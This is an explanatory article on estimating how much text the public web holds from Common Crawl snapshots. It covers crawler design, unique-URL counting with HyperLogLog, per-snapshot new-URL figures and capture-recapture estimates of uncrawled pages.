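# Estimating the total amount of web text from Common Crawl snapshots

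## What a Common Crawl snapshot is and what is being estimated

Common Crawl is a nonprofit organisation, founded in 2007, that copies a sample of the public web most months and makes the copies freely available. It reports that its collection holds more than 300 billion pages. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano, 2026) calls Common Crawl the foundation of most language model pretraining datasets, open and commercial, and traces the web portions of GPT's and Llama's training data back to it.

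Each Common Crawl release, or snapshot, holds around two billion pages, far less than the whole web. But researchers can use a long run of snapshots to estimate how much text the public web holds. They count the distinct pages across snapshots, estimate what share of the web's pages those are, scale up to a total, and multiply by the average amount of text per page.

The newest snapshot, CC-MAIN-2026-43, covers a crawl that ran from 5 to 18 October 2026. It collected 2.16 billion pages, or 371.19 TiB of uncompressed content (a TiB is about 1.1 trillion bytes), according to Common Crawl's *October 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). About 830 million of the addresses were new to the archive. The September crawl was nearly the same size, with 2.17 billion pages and 361.4 TiB (*September 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026), and August's had 2.14 billion pages and 360 TiB. Over the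 past year, the monthly crawls reported on Common Crawl's blog have ranged from 1.97 billion pages (March 2026) to 2.61 billion (October 2025).

### How the crawler picks its pages

A crawler is a program that requests a web page much as a browser does, stores what the server returns, and collects the links to find more pages. *Common Crawl* (Nagel, 2023), a slide deck by one of the organisation's engineers, reported that an average monthly crawl at the time held 3 billion captured pages, which linked to more than 25 billion different addresses. The crawler can therefore fetch only a minority of the addresses it has found each month, and it needs a rule for choosing which.

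Common Crawl starts from a database of known addresses, the CrawlDb, which held 25 billion addresses in early 2023. It adds more before each crawl. According to Nagel, about 4 billion came from links in the preceding crawl and another 4 billion from sitemaps, files where site owners list their own pages. A quick, shallow crawl outward from 40 million home pages added about 1.5 billion more.

Common Crawl then ranks domains. It uses three monthly crawls to map which domains link to which, and scores each domain by harmonic centrality. The score of a domain x is the sum of 1/d(y, x) over every other domain y, where d(y, x) is the smallest number of links that leads from y to x. A domain scores high if much of the web can reach it in one or two links, and zero if no other domain links to it. Nagel preferred this measure to PageRank, Google's original ranking method, because it is harder for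 link spammers to manipulate.

A domain's rank then limits how many addresses it can contribute. A domain is a registered name such as wikipedia.org, and a host is one named site within it, such as en.wikipedia.org. In 2022 a top-ranked domain could contribute up to 35 million addresses, with at most 150,000 from any single host. A domain that was ranked last or new to the crawler could contribute up to 1,000, with at most 800 per host. Limits for the remaining domains fell between these on a logarithmic scale. Snapshots have since shrunk from about 3 billion pages to just over 2 billion, so today's limits may well differ. Rank still matters, however, because Paris and colleagues describe each monthly fetch list as coming from the previous CrawlDb, ranked by harmonic centrality.

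Politeness rules also limit how much of a host the crawler can fetch. It waited at least five seconds between requests to the same host, so a crawl of about two weeks can make at most about 242,000 requests to any one host, whatever that host's budget. A host with tens of millions of pages therefore cannot appear whole in a single snapshot. The crawler also obeys robots.txt, the file in which a site's owner lists the paths that crawlers should not visit. Nagel noted that this excludes significant parts of the web, especially social media. Of the 4 billion addresses on a typical fetch list, about 3 billion produced a page, and the rest failed because of error codes, robots.txt refusals, network trouble or failed machines.

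The crawler also tracks how often each page changes, and it returns less and less often to pages that seldom or never change. Common Crawl (2026), in a post on measuring how much of a website it holds, gives its own site as an example. The number of the site's pages that the CrawlDb lists as already fetched has been rising steadily, while the number fetched in any one crawl is much smaller. A page missing from October's snapshot may be in last year's. An estimate therefore needs the union of many snapshots, meaning the set of distinct addresses found in at least one of them.

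### What a release contains

Common Crawl publishes each snapshot in three main forms:

- WARC files hold the raw captures: the HTML as the server sent it, along with the technical headers and the time of the fetch.
- WAT files hold metadata computed from the captures, including the links on each page.
- WET files hold the plain text, without the HTML markup but with menus, headers and footers left in.

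A snapshot's files come with an index of page addresses, so a researcher can look up or count pages without downloading the archive. The compressed WARC files for October take up 86.19 TiB, while the WET files, which hold the extracted text, take up 5.85 TiB. This suggests that text is a small part of a web page.

The crawler does not fetch a page's images or style sheets. It also truncates files at 5 MiB (1 MiB before March 2025), which rarely affects ordinary articles but can remove the end of a long PDF.

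Common Crawl shuffles the captures before writing them out, so each WARC file is close to a random sample of its snapshot. The October snapshot has 100,000 of these files, each with roughly 21,600 captures, and a handful of files is enough to estimate the average amount of text on a crawled page.

### Five things people count as pages

"Pages" in a statistic about the web can mean any of five things, and the totals differ by large factors.

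- Captures are stored fetches. If the crawler fetches one address in ten different months, that makes ten captures.
- Unique URLs are web addresses, each counted once however often the crawler fetched it.
- Distinct contents are different things found at those addresses. Common Crawl recognises them by a content digest, a short fingerprint computed from the exact bytes of the fetch.
- Pages alive today are the addresses that would still return a page if someone asked now.
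- Pages in a search index are those that a search engine has chosen to store and can show in its results.

For example, a newspaper article might have two URLs, the ordinary one and a copy with a tracking code on the end. The crawler fetches the ordinary URL in March, June and September, and the copy in September, and the server returns the same bytes each time. The archive then has four captures, two unique URLs and one distinct piece of content. If the newspaper later closes and switches off its server, neither page is live, though Google may keep listing one for a while.

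The headline figures are nearly always counts of captures. Project Timestamper's *Timestamping a giant record of the Web* (2026) counted 339 billion captures in the whole archive as of late September 2026. Nagel's last totals, for early 2023, were 240 billion captures of 70 billion unique URLs, or about 3.4 captures per URL. Scaling up the number of captures by a share calculated for unique URLs would therefore make the estimated size of the web about 3.4 times too large. Common Crawl's home page still advertises 3–5 billion new pages each month, but October's release had 2.16 billion captures in total, so the advertised figure does not fit recent releases under any of these definitions.

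A single snapshot also contains repeats. Common Crawl's statistics page sorts captures into new URLs, revisits to URLs from earlier crawls, and duplicates, where the crawler fetched the same URL twice in one crawl. A snapshot therefore has fewer unique URLs and fewer distinct contents than captures.

You can't tell from the number of captures or URLs how many pages are still live. The archive keeps its copy after a page disappears, so the union of snapshots keeps growing even if the web does not. Text from a dead page can still be used to train a model, so it would be odd to exclude it from the stock on principle. But search engines tend to drop dead pages, so eighteen years of accumulated URLs are not directly comparable with a current search index.

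Common Crawl is compared with a search index, rather than with the entire web, because the number of possible web pages is unlimited. Servers generate many pages on request, using the visitor's location, cookies, the time of day and any parameters in the address. When Behrendt (2022), in *Which percentage of the web is contained in common crawl?*, asked Common Crawl's mailing list what share of the web it holds, Henry Thompson of the University of Edinburgh replied that the question has no answer. Allison (2025), in *CC as % of the web?*, asked again three years later, and Thompson answered "0%, to quite a few decimal places". Rich Skrenta, Common Crawl's executive director, added that crawlers that push on aggressively tend to run into endless unhelpful content.

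The estimate scales up from a snapshot's share of a population, so that population must be finite. The usual choice is the indexed web, the pages held in search-engine indexes, which in practice means Google's index. Google has already spent money deciding which pages are worth storing, so the endless calendars and auto-generated listings are mostly excluded. However, Google does not publish the list of pages, and it chooses them for search rather than for collecting text.

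A snapshot can contain far fewer pages from a site than a search engine's index does, even when the site is reputable. In a mailing-list thread, *Incomplete crawl of a specific website?*, a Common Crawl engineer found 128,000 URLs from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in the December 2019 crawl, about a tenth of the number Bing and Google reported for the same site. The engineer's first explanation was the limits on pages per domain and host.

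Common Crawl also holds some pages that no search engine indexes. In *Will we run out of data?*, the best-known estimate of this kind, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) set these pages aside because they think the pages are probably of very low quality and would be filtered out before training anyway. That seems right for spam, but it is less convincing for pages that left the index only because their site closed.

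### The quantity and the formula

The estimate is an amount of text, measured in tokens. Before a language model reads text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, typically short words and fragments of longer ones. Each piece is one token. In English, a token is about 0.8 words, or four bytes of plain text. The exact count depends on the tokenizer, but Villalobos and colleagues found that the common ones do not differ greatly. Tokens are a better unit than words, because "word" has no clear meaning in languages written without spaces, and better than file size, which depends on how the file is compressed.

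The raw text stock is the total number of tokens on the pages in question, before adjusting for quality or repeated use. Model developers discard much web text as too poor to be useful, which reduces the supply, but they can train on the rest several times, which effectively increases it.

Developers have made language models more capable largely by training bigger models on more text. They work from scaling laws, which are fitted curves that relate a model's performance to its size and the amount of training data, and which imply that size and data should grow together. The stock of human writing therefore limits how far this approach can go before developers must repeat text, generate it artificially or find it outside the public web. Villalobos and colleagues forecast that training sets would reach roughly the size of the available stock between 2026 and 2032.

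The chain of estimation fits on one line:

stock = (U / s) × B × T

- U is the number of unique URLs in the union of the snapshots.
- s is the share of the indexed web, that is, U divided by the number of indexed pages.
- B is the average number of bytes of plain text on a page.
- T is the number of tokens per byte, about a quarter for English.

As a toy example, if the union holds 100 addresses and these are a quarter of the indexed web, there are 400 indexed pages. If each page yields 2,000 bytes of text, the total is 800,000 bytes. At a quarter of a token per byte, the stock is 200,000 tokens. Because the formula only multiplies and divides, an error of a factor of two in any one term, with the others held fixed, puts the answer off by the same factor.

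The formula assumes that B, which researchers measure on pages Common Crawl fetched, also holds for the indexed pages it did not fetch. It also counts text by address, so an article indexed at two addresses is counted twice in the raw stock.

There is a shorter route to the first quotient. U / s is just the number of indexed pages, N, and a researcher can try to estimate N directly from a search engine. Villalobos and colleagues did this, and multiplying N × B × T gave them about 510 trillion tokens for 2024. (Their equation has one more term, (1 + g) raised to the number of years since the base year, where g is the yearly growth of the stock. It equals 1 in the base year and matters only for projections.)

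The two routes are not always independent. If someone estimates N first and then divides U by N to get s, U cancels out, and the number of pages in Common Crawl has no effect on the answer. The archive then contributes only B, the text on an average page. Counting the union improves the estimate of the total only if s comes from another source, such as sampling pages from a search index and checking how many are in the archive.

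## Counting distinct pages and texts across snapshots

The first term in the formula, U, is the number of unique URLs across all the snapshots. Adding up the snapshots' sizes overestimates U. The twelve snapshots that Common Crawl announced on its blog from November 2025 to October 2026 total 25.9 billion captures, but the crawler fetched many URLs in more than one of those months.

A snapshot now rarely contains the same URL twice. Common Crawl's breakdown of the March 2025 snapshot by type of domain shows about 2.73 billion captures of 2.715 billion URLs, so 0.5% of captures were repeats.

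Older snapshots are much worse. Thompson (2017), in *Pages versus URLs, and uniqueness of WAT file entries*, asked Common Crawl's mailing list why the April 2014 snapshot had 2.64 billion captures but only 1.72 billion URLs. Sebastian Nagel, the Common Crawl engineer, blamed redirects. When a page has gone, many servers send the visitor to the home page or a login page instead of returning an error. The crawler followed these redirects without checking whether it already had the target, so a site with many dead links could put its home page into the snapshot again and again. (The limit was 100 copies, because each crawl ran in 100 segments and a URL could appear only once in each.)

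Another list member, Tom Morris, then checked about 1% of that snapshot's index. The 26.2 million captures in that sample came from 17.0 million unique URLs, or 11.9 million after he removed everything after the question mark in each address. Some of those endings select different pages, such as individual threads in a forum, but others don't change what the server returns. A count of unique URLs therefore probably overstates the number of different pages.

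### The union of two snapshots

Let n₁ and n₂ be the numbers of unique URLs in two snapshots, and I the number of URLs they share. Adding n₁ and n₂ counts each shared URL twice, so

union = n₁ + n₂ − I.

Common Crawl charts the overlap between snapshots as Jaccard similarity, J, which is the number of shared items divided by the number of items in either snapshot:

J = I / (n₁ + n₂ − I).

Multiplying both sides by the denominator and collecting the terms in I gives I(1 + J) = J(n₁ + n₂). Therefore

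I = J(n₁ + n₂) / (1 + J), and union = (n₁ + n₂) / (1 + J).

If J is 0, the sizes simply add. If J is 1, the snapshots are identical and the union is half the sum.

Jaccard similarity is easily confused with containment, the share of one snapshot's items that also appear in the other. Sebastian Nagel (2017), announcing the July 2017 crawl, wrote that about 18% of its 2.89 billion URLs overlapped with June's, and that the two crawls together covered over 5 billion URLs. Read literally, 18% is the containment, so the crawls shared about 0.52 billion URLs. If Nagel took the number from the Jaccard chart, they shared 18% of the union, or more than 0.9 billion. For two snapshots of equal size with containment g, the Jaccard similarity is J = g/(2 − g), so 18% containment gives a Jaccard similarity of just under 10%.

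The release announcements for the two newest snapshots give enough information to bound their overlap. Of the 2.16 billion pages in the October 2026 snapshot, Common Crawl counted 830 million with URLs that no earlier crawl had visited. At most 1.33 billion of October's URLs can therefore also be in the September snapshot, which had 2.17 billion pages. Together, the two snapshots contain between 3.0 and 4.3 billion distinct URLs, and J is at most 0.44.

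### Why pairwise overlaps are not enough

With three snapshots, the formula needs a term that no pair can supply:

union = n₁ + n₂ + n₃ − I₁₂ − I₁₃ − I₂₃ + I₁₂₃

The number of distinct URLs across three snapshots depends on how many URLs are in all three, as well as on the snapshot sizes and pairwise overlaps. Suppose each snapshot has 100 URLs and each pair shares 20. If the same 20 URLs are in all three snapshots, the union is 300 − 60 + 20 = 260 URLs. If no URL is in all three, the union is 300 − 60 = 240.

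The gap between the possible totals widens as snapshots are added. With twelve snapshots of 100 URLs each, every pair might share exactly 5. If those are always the same 5 URLs, the union is 5 + 12 × 95 = 1,145. If each shared URL is in exactly two snapshots, the 66 pairs account for 66 × 5 = 330 duplicates, and the union is 1,200 − 330 = 870. A full calculation for a hundred snapshots would need the overlap of every combination of snapshots, and there are too many to compute.

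Common Crawl has some of both patterns. Paris and colleagues studied 51 crawls from 2020 to 2025, counting domains rather than URLs. They fitted a simple model, in which every domain is equally likely to appear in a crawl, first to the pairwise overlaps and then to the unions of successive crawls. The two fits disagreed visibly. The pairwise fit mostly picked up domains that keep coming back, while the fit to the unions was more sensitive to domains that turn up and vanish. The fits came much closer once the model had a permanent core, about 40% of the population, that appears in every crawl. (The main purpose of the model is to infer how much the crawler misses.)

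So the union has to be counted directly. Common Crawl publishes the number of unique URLs in the last 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 9 and 12 crawls, and Paris and colleagues found that this number rises ever more slowly as the window gets longer. In an early example from the 2017 announcement, the May, June and July crawls together held more than 6 billion unique URLs, while three snapshots of July's size would total 8.7 billion. Windows from different years aren't quite comparable, because twelve crawls have spanned anywhere from 0.9 to 2.1 years.

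### Counting billions of URLs with HyperLogLog

An exact count requires storing every distinct URL. Even if each URL were shortened to an 8-byte fingerprint, 70 billion of them would take up 560 gigabytes. Common Crawl instead uses HyperLogLog, a method that estimates the number of distinct items from a few kilobytes of data, called a sketch. Common Crawl gives the error rate as 1%.

HyperLogLog relies on the fact that rare patterns tend to show up only in large collections. If someone reports that the longest run of heads they saw began a session of coin tosses and was ten long, they probably tried about a thousand times. With URLs it works like this:

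1. A hash function turns the URL into a string of bits that looks random. The same URL always gives the same string.
2. The first 14 bits pick one of 16,384 counters.
3. In the remaining bits, the program finds the position of the first 1. Half of all strings have it in position 1, a quarter in position 2, an eighth in position 3, and so on.
4. If that position is higher than the number in the counter, it replaces the number. Otherwise nothing changes.

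Suppose a URL's first 14 bits point to counter 5 and the rest begin 0001. The first 1 is in position 4, so if the counter is at 3, it goes up to 4. If the crawler fetches the URL again next month, the bits are the same and the counter stays at 4, no matter how many times this is repeated.

With m counters holding the values M₁ to Mₘ, the estimate is

number of distinct items ≈ 0.72 × m² / (2^−M₁ + 2^−M₂ + … + 2^−Mₘ).

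This average keeps a few unusually high counters from dominating the result. With m counters, the typical error is about 1.04/√m, or 0.8% for 16,384 counters. Each counter fits in 6 bits, so the sketch takes 12 kilobytes, whether it covers a million URLs or a hundred billion.

The program can also merge the sketches of two snapshots by keeping the larger of the two values for each counter. The result is exactly the sketch it would have produced by reading both snapshots, because the highest position in the union must be the highest in one snapshot or the other. One small sketch per snapshot is therefore enough to estimate the size of the union of any selection of snapshots.

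Intersections have no equivalent trick. The overlap has to be calculated by subtracting the union from the combined size of the snapshots, which magnifies errors. Two snapshots of 2.16 billion items each, with a Jaccard similarity of 0.18, share 659 million items and have a union of 3.66 billion. A 1% error in the union is 37 million, which is tolerable. If the similarity is 0.01, they share only 43 million items, and a 1% error in the union is also 43 million, so the estimated overlap could easily be zero or double the true value.

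Differences between large unions have the same problem. If the archive holds about 100 billion unique URLs, a 1% error is a billion URLs, more than any snapshot in the table below added in the past year. The errors in the before and after totals mostly cancel, because nearly all the counters have the same values in both sketches. But a snapshot that adds 0.7% to the union raises only about a hundred of the 16,384 counters. By a rough calculation, the number of new URLs therefore has an error of about 10%, even if both totals are accurate to 1%.

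### New URLs per snapshot

The number of new URLs is more useful here than any pairwise overlap. A URL is new if no earlier crawl visited it, so each snapshot enlarges the union by exactly its number of new URLs. Common Crawl usually states this number when it announces a snapshot, as in *November 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Ostendorff, Stewart and Çelikkanat, 2025). Over the past year, the highest figure in these posts was October's 830 million, followed by 783 million in *December 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Vaughan and Nagel, 2025). The lowest was 479 million, in *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Foppiano, Paris and Çelikkanat, 2026).

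The table gives the figures from the announcements for nine of the last twelve snapshots, with two earlier ones for comparison. The last column is the number of new URLs divided by the number of pages.

| Snapshot | Pages (billions) | New URLs (millions) | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| November/December 2020 | 2.64 | 1,400 | 53% |
| July 2025 | 2.42 | 763 | 32% |
| November 2025 | 2.29 | 636 | 28% |
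| December 2025 | 2.16 | 783 | 36% |
| February 2026 | 2.10 | 626 | 30% |
| April 2026 | 2.19 | 661 | 30% |
| May 2026 | 2.16 | 668 | 31% |
| June 2026 | 2.10 | 479 | 23% |
| August 2026 | 2.14 | 700 | 33% |
| September 2026 | 2.17 | 587 | 27% |
| October 2026 | 2.16 | 830 | 38% |

The nine recent snapshots added an average of 663 million new URLs each, or 31% of their pages. Almost all of the other 69% were URLs already in the archive. The year's twelve snapshots contain at least 7.6 billion unique URLs, which is the sum of November's 2.29 billion pages and the new URLs in the eight later snapshots, and at most 25.9 billion.

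New URLs per snapshot have roughly halved since late 2020. About a third of the drop comes from smaller snapshots, and the rest comes from a lower share of new URLs in each one. At 2020's share of 53%, a snapshot of 2.16 billion pages would still contain more than 1.1 billion new URLs.

Late 2020 is not a representative starting point, however. According to Common Crawl's older announcements, 960 million of 3.1 billion pages were new in January 2020 (31%), and 1 billion of 3.15 billion in July and August 2021 (32%). Today's share is therefore within the earlier range, but the number of new pages has fallen below its earlier range. The lowest count in those announcements for 2019 to 2023 is 850 million, in December 2019, and none of the recent snapshots in the table reached it.

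### The cumulative total

Nagel's slides gave 70 billion unique URLs and 240 billion captures for February 2023. Project Timestamper's count of 339 billion captures in September 2026 implies an increase of about 99 billion since February 2023. If 31% of those captures were of new URLs, the number of unique URLs has grown by about 31 billion, to roughly 100 billion.

A second method gives a similar answer. Common Crawl has released about three dozen snapshots since then, and at 0.7 billion new URLs each they would add 25 billion, for a total of 95 billion. The current total is therefore probably 95–100 billion unique URLs. It would be 93 billion if the average share of new URLs was as low as June's 23%, and 108 billion if it was as high as October's 38%. This uncertainty is small compared with that of the other terms in the formula.

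Using captures in place of URLs is a much bigger mistake, and one figure in the best-known estimate makes it easy to make. Villalobos and colleagues describe Common Crawl as over 250 billion web pages, but estimate that it holds 130 trillion tokens, at 7,000 bytes of text per page and 4 bytes per token. That works out to about 75 billion pages (130 trillion × 4 / 7,000). At the same rates, 250 billion pages would hold about 440 trillion tokens.

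The two page counts make sense if 250 billion is the number of captures and 75 billion is the number of unique URLs. Both are a little above Nagel's figures from the year before, and the ratio of 3.3 captures per URL is close to Nagel's 3.4. By coincidence, Villalobos and colleagues also put Google's index at about 250 billion pages. A reader who compared that with the 250 billion captures would wrongly conclude that Common Crawl had already collected the entire indexed web.

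### How seeds and revisits bend the growth curve

The curve of unique URLs over time depends on how much of the web is left to find, but also on where the crawler gets its addresses, which has changed several times.

From 2008 to 2012 Common Crawl ran its own crawler and made three large collections. Nagel counts 8.5 billion captures of 6.7 billion unique URLs in them, or only about 1.3 per URL. The search engine blekko then donated its rankings and metadata for 140 million websites and 22 billion pages. From 2013 to 2015 Common Crawl could take its seeds, the addresses a crawl starts from, from this list, so it had little need to discover pages itself.

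The steady donations of URLs stopped in early 2015. Common Crawl's statistics page notes that the number of unique items across a run of recent crawls then fell. Occasional donations of up to 400 million URLs followed, but Nagel says these were not enough to keep the crawler supplied. Common Crawl has been able to extend the crawl by itself only since autumn 2016. For the July 2017 crawl, for instance, Nagel's team started from the home pages of the 50 million most popular hosts. They added 300 million new URLs found within four links of those pages and another 250 million chosen at random from the hosts' sitemaps.

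The curve can flatten because the crawler has run short of addresses, and steepen because it has a new supply. The web did not shrink in 2015 or suddenly grow in late 2016.

A rapid rise in the number of unique URLs can also come from spam, which adds no useful text. In October 2017 the crawler ran into a cluster of spam sites and fetched 56 million pages, 1.5% of that crawl, from 70,000 domains. Links pointed to 2.5 billion more subdomains in the same cluster. Common Crawl responded by limiting the number of subdomains per domain and blocking the worst clusters, but the spam pages it had already fetched still count as unique URLs.

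Revisits also affect the curve, because a snapshot has room for about two billion pages and each page the crawler fetches again takes the place of a possible new one. Nearly every page was new when the archive was young, but the crawler's list now has tens of billions of addresses, and those that change have to be fetched again. The crawler limits revisits by returning less and less often to pages that don't change and by waiting longer before returning to URLs whose content duplicates another's. Both rules make neighbouring snapshots overlap less than they would if pages were chosen at random, because an unchanging page fetched in September is unlikely to be on October's list.

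The fall in new URLs since 2020 is weak evidence that Common Crawl is running out of new pages to crawl, because smaller snapshots and more revisits would produce the same fall even if the supply of unseen pages were unlimited.

### From addresses to texts

Counting unique URLs gives the number of addresses rather than the stock of text, and the text at one address can change over the years.

A content digest ignores a page's address and depends on its exact bytes, which change often. A clock, a visitor counter or a list of recent headlines is enough to give an unchanged article a new digest, so counting digests can count the same text more than once. The April 2014 snapshot that Thompson asked about had 2.25 billion distinct digests for 1.72 billion URLs. Many addresses had evidently returned slightly different bytes within a single crawl.

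Digests hardly overlap between snapshots, even though about two thirds of the addresses are old ones. Common Crawl notes that the content overlaps are about as small as the 1% error of the sketches, so they are barely distinguishable from zero. This is partly because the revisit rules favour pages that change. But a changed page often has much the same text as before, so the low overlap overstates how much text is new.

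A better test is to extract the text first and compare that. *RefinedGAW* (Idahl, Astappiev et al., 2026) did this for the German Academic Web, an archive of German university websites separate from Common Crawl. The archive consists of 26 crawls, made about twice a year between October 2012 and June 2025, each starting from the same list of about 150 domains.

The 26 crawls contain 1.88 billion captures of HTML pages. Idahl and colleagues stripped out the markup and boilerplate and dropped texts of 300 characters or fewer, which left 786 million texts. Removing duplicates reduced these by 86%, to 111 million. Of the distinct texts, 32% appeared in at least two crawls and 68% in only one, so much of the repetition must come from texts that the crawler captured several times within a crawl, or that stayed online for many years.

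PDFs lasted longer, with 58% of the distinct PDF texts appearing in more than one crawl. Digests do work for PDFs, because a PDF normally stays the same, byte for byte, after upload. Exact comparison of the files cut 84.9 million PDF captures to 15.0 million, and comparing the extracted text of the remaining files removed only another 18%.

These percentages don't apply to Common Crawl. The German crawler revisits the same universities every time, so it should collect the same text more often than a crawler that samples the whole web. But Idahl and colleagues merged only exact matches, so a staff page with one new phone number counts as a new text. The share of nearly identical text that recurs must therefore be higher than 32%.

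Idahl and colleagues also compared their archive with FineWeb2, a multilingual dataset built from Common Crawl. They looked for matching URLs, and separately for similar text using MinHash, which compares the sets of five-word sequences in two documents. Among their German HTML pages, 6% had a URL that was also in FineWeb2's German portion, and 11% had a likely text match, though some of these matches are false. Text overlapped more than URLs did, presumably because many passages appear on more than one site. For German PDFs, which they compared with a sister dataset called FinePDFs, the overlap was 17% for URLs and 16% for text.

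Removing near-duplicates across snapshots also greatly reduces the amount of text in Common Crawl. In 2024, Hugging Face's team for the original FineWeb, an English training dataset, compared removing near-duplicates within each snapshot separately with removing them across all snapshots. The second approach left far less text, but the team chose the first because models trained on the resulting data performed better.

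U and the other terms in the estimate must therefore use the same unit. If U is the 95–100 billion unique URLs, then s must be a share of indexed URLs and B the average text per URL. The total amount of distinct text would be smaller, but digests can't be used to measure the difference because almost every capture appears new. The German archive covers too narrow a part of the web to provide a correction.

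## What overlap reveals about pages never fetched

A count of unique URLs covers only the pages that the crawler has fetched, but the overlap between snapshots gives a clue to how many it has never fetched. The smaller the fraction of URLs that two random samples of the web have in common, the larger the web must be relative to the samples.

Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way. Suppose someone nets 100 fish in a lake, marks them and puts them back. A week later they net 50 fish, 10 of them marked. Marked fish make up a fifth of the second catch, so the 100 marked fish are probably about a fifth of all the fish in the lake, which puts the total at about 500.

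For two snapshots, let n₁ and n₂ be their numbers of URLs, m the number of URLs in both, and N the number of pages the crawler could have fetched. The first snapshot's share of all those pages is n₁/N, and its share of the second snapshot is m/n₂. If the second snapshot is a random sample, these two shares should be about equal, so

N = n₁ × n₂ / m.

*Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage from Longitudinal Set Intersections* (Paris, Paris and Baumann, 2026) traces this formula to C. G. J. Petersen's 1896 study of plaice and Frederick Lincoln's 1930 study of waterfowl. In 1998 Steve Lawrence and Lee Giles applied it to the URLs they found through six search engines. They treated the result as a lower bound because search engines tend to find the same pages, which inflates the overlap. In 2004 Adrian Dobra and Stephen Fienberg reanalysed the data with a model in which some pages are easier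 to find than others, and estimated roughly two and a half times as many pages.

The formula assumes that the population stays the same between the two samples, that every page has the same chance of selection, and that selection for one sample does not affect selection for the other. Common Crawl's snapshots violate all three assumptions.

### Two snapshots from 2022

*ClueWeb22* (2022), a paper about a dataset of ten billion pages from a commercial search engine, includes a direct comparison of two Common Crawl snapshots. Without repeated URLs and failed fetches, the July 2022 snapshot had 3.1 billion pages and the August one had 2.6 billion. Only 104.3 million URLs were in both, or 3.4% of July's. The formula therefore gives

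N = 3.1 billion × 2.6 billion / 104.3 million ≈ 77 billion pages.

With 104 million shared URLs, the random error in this number is about a hundredth of a percent, so any serious error must come from the assumptions.

About six months later, Nagel put the number of unique URLs in the archive at 70 billion. Taken at face value, the two figures mean that Common Crawl had already collected 90% of the pages it could reach and had only about 7 billion left to find. It has since found another 25–30 billion.

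Part of the explanation is that the two numbers count different things. The 70 billion URLs had accumulated since 2008, and many of those pages no longer existed by 2022. The 77 billion is an estimate of the pages available in the summer of 2022, so the archive can grow larger than that.

But the estimate of 77 billion is also unreliable. In announcing the July 2017 crawl, Nagel reported an overlap of about 18% with the June crawl. If the two crawls were about the same size, the formula gives only 16 billion pages for 2017. The nearly fivefold rise over the next five years more likely reflects changes in how the crawler chose its pages than growth of the web, though the web presumably grew too.

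### What pushes the estimate up or down

Pages disappear and new ones appear between crawls. If a share α of July's pages still existed in August, the overlap is α times what it would otherwise be, and the formula returns N/α instead of N. If 3% of pages disappear each month, the estimate from neighbouring crawls is only about 3% too high, but the error becomes serious for crawls that are years apart.

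Deliberate revisits lower the estimate. In *Question about the process of crawling*, Kim (2023) asked Common Crawl's mailing list whether the crawler ever returns to the same URL. Nagel replied that about 60% of the captures in recent crawls were revisits. When a page is revisited depends on the URL's score, the server's response, the file type, whether the page changed between earlier fetches, and a random factor. A site's home page, for instance, should be refetched from time to time.

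Even a few such pages per site would change the estimate a great deal. The July and August 2022 snapshots had 31.5 million domains in common. If the crawler always fetched the home page of each of these domains, those pages would make up 31.5 million of the 104.3 million shared URLs but provide no information about the size of the rest of the web. Excluding them from both snapshots and the overlap raises the estimate from 77 billion to 108 billion pages. With two such pages per domain, the estimate would be 187 billion.

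The crawler tends to skip unchanged and duplicate pages, which reduces the overlap between neighbouring snapshots and raises the estimate. If this skipping halved the overlap, the correct estimate would be 39 billion.

The size of the crawler's database suggests that skipping had a large effect. The crawler can only choose from addresses in its database, which held about 25 billion in early 2023. Random draws of 3.1 and 2.6 billion from those addresses would share about 320 million, three times the actual overlap. Addresses added to the database between the crawls probably explain some of the gap, and skipping probably explains much of the rest.

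Popular pages also have a better chance of selection than obscure ones. The ClueWeb22 dataset makes it possible to see how much this matters, because it comes in three nested sizes. The smallest holds the pages that people are most likely to reach through the search engine, and the larger two add progressively less popular ones. Each can serve as the second sample alongside Common Crawl's July 2022 snapshot:

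| Second sample | Pages | URLs shared with July 2022 | Implied N |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClueWeb22-B (most popular) | 200 million | 27.6 million | 22 billion |
| ClueWeb22-A | 2 billion | 141.3 million | 44 billion |
| ClueWeb22-L (includes obscure pages) | 10 billion | 444.3 million | 70 billion |
| Common Crawl, August 2022 | 2.6 billion | 104.3 million | 77 billion |

The same snapshot gives an estimate of 22 billion or 70 billion pages, depending on how popular the pages in the other sample are. Common Crawl favours well-linked pages, which also tend to do well in search results, so its overlap with the most popular pages is high and the estimate is low. Even the largest ClueWeb22 set was selected by popularity, so there is no reason to think the estimate would stop at 70 billion if the set included less popular pages.

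### Separating survival from coverage

Paris, Paris and Baumann correct for turnover by using a long series of crawls instead of two. They model the web as an urn of N URLs. Between one crawl and the next, a share α of the URLs (the survival rate) remains and new URLs replace the rest, so N stays constant. The crawler then draws M URLs at random, so per-crawl coverage, c, is M/N.

They derive the overlap between two crawls in two steps:

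1. Take any URL from one crawl. The probability that it still exists t crawls later is α multiplied by itself t times, or α^t.
2. If it still exists, the probability that the crawler draws it again is M/N, which is c.

The share of one crawl's URLs that reappear t crawls later is therefore

containment = c × α^t.

For example, if coverage is 0.5 and survival is 0.8, then 40% of a crawl's URLs reappear in the first crawl after it, 32% in the second, and 25.6% in the third. These percentages alone are enough to work out both parameters. Each is 0.8 times the one before, which gives the survival rate, and dividing the first by that rate gives the coverage, 0.4/0.8 = 0.5.

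This last step estimates how much two independent samples would overlap if they were taken at the same moment, before any pages could disappear. An archive normally has no such pair, and comparing a crawl with itself would give 100%, so coverage has to be extrapolated from crawls made at different times. This takes more than two crawls, because a single overlap of 40% could mean 50% coverage with 80% of pages surviving, or 40% coverage with no turnover.

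Real overlaps are noisier, so Paris, Paris and Baumann fit a line to all the pairs at once. Taking logarithms turns the formula into

log(containment) = log c + t × log α.

This is a straight line on a graph of log(containment) against the time between crawls. The line's slope gives the survival rate, and its height at zero gives the coverage.

### The test on German university sites

Paris, Paris and Baumann tested the method on 15 crawls from the German Academic Web, the archive of university sites that Idahl and colleagues searched for repeated texts. The crawls date from December 2013 to December 2021, and each followed links outward level by level and stopped at about 100 million records.

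The 15 crawls form 105 pairs, and the line fitted them well, with an R² of 0.95 (1 would be a perfect fit). Paris, Paris and Baumann estimated a yearly survival rate of 73% and a coverage of 46%. At 100 million records per crawl, the crawlable set would be about 217 million. At that survival rate, half of the URLs disappear within 2.2 years, which is close to the half-life of about two years that Wallace Koehler found by tracking individual web pages.

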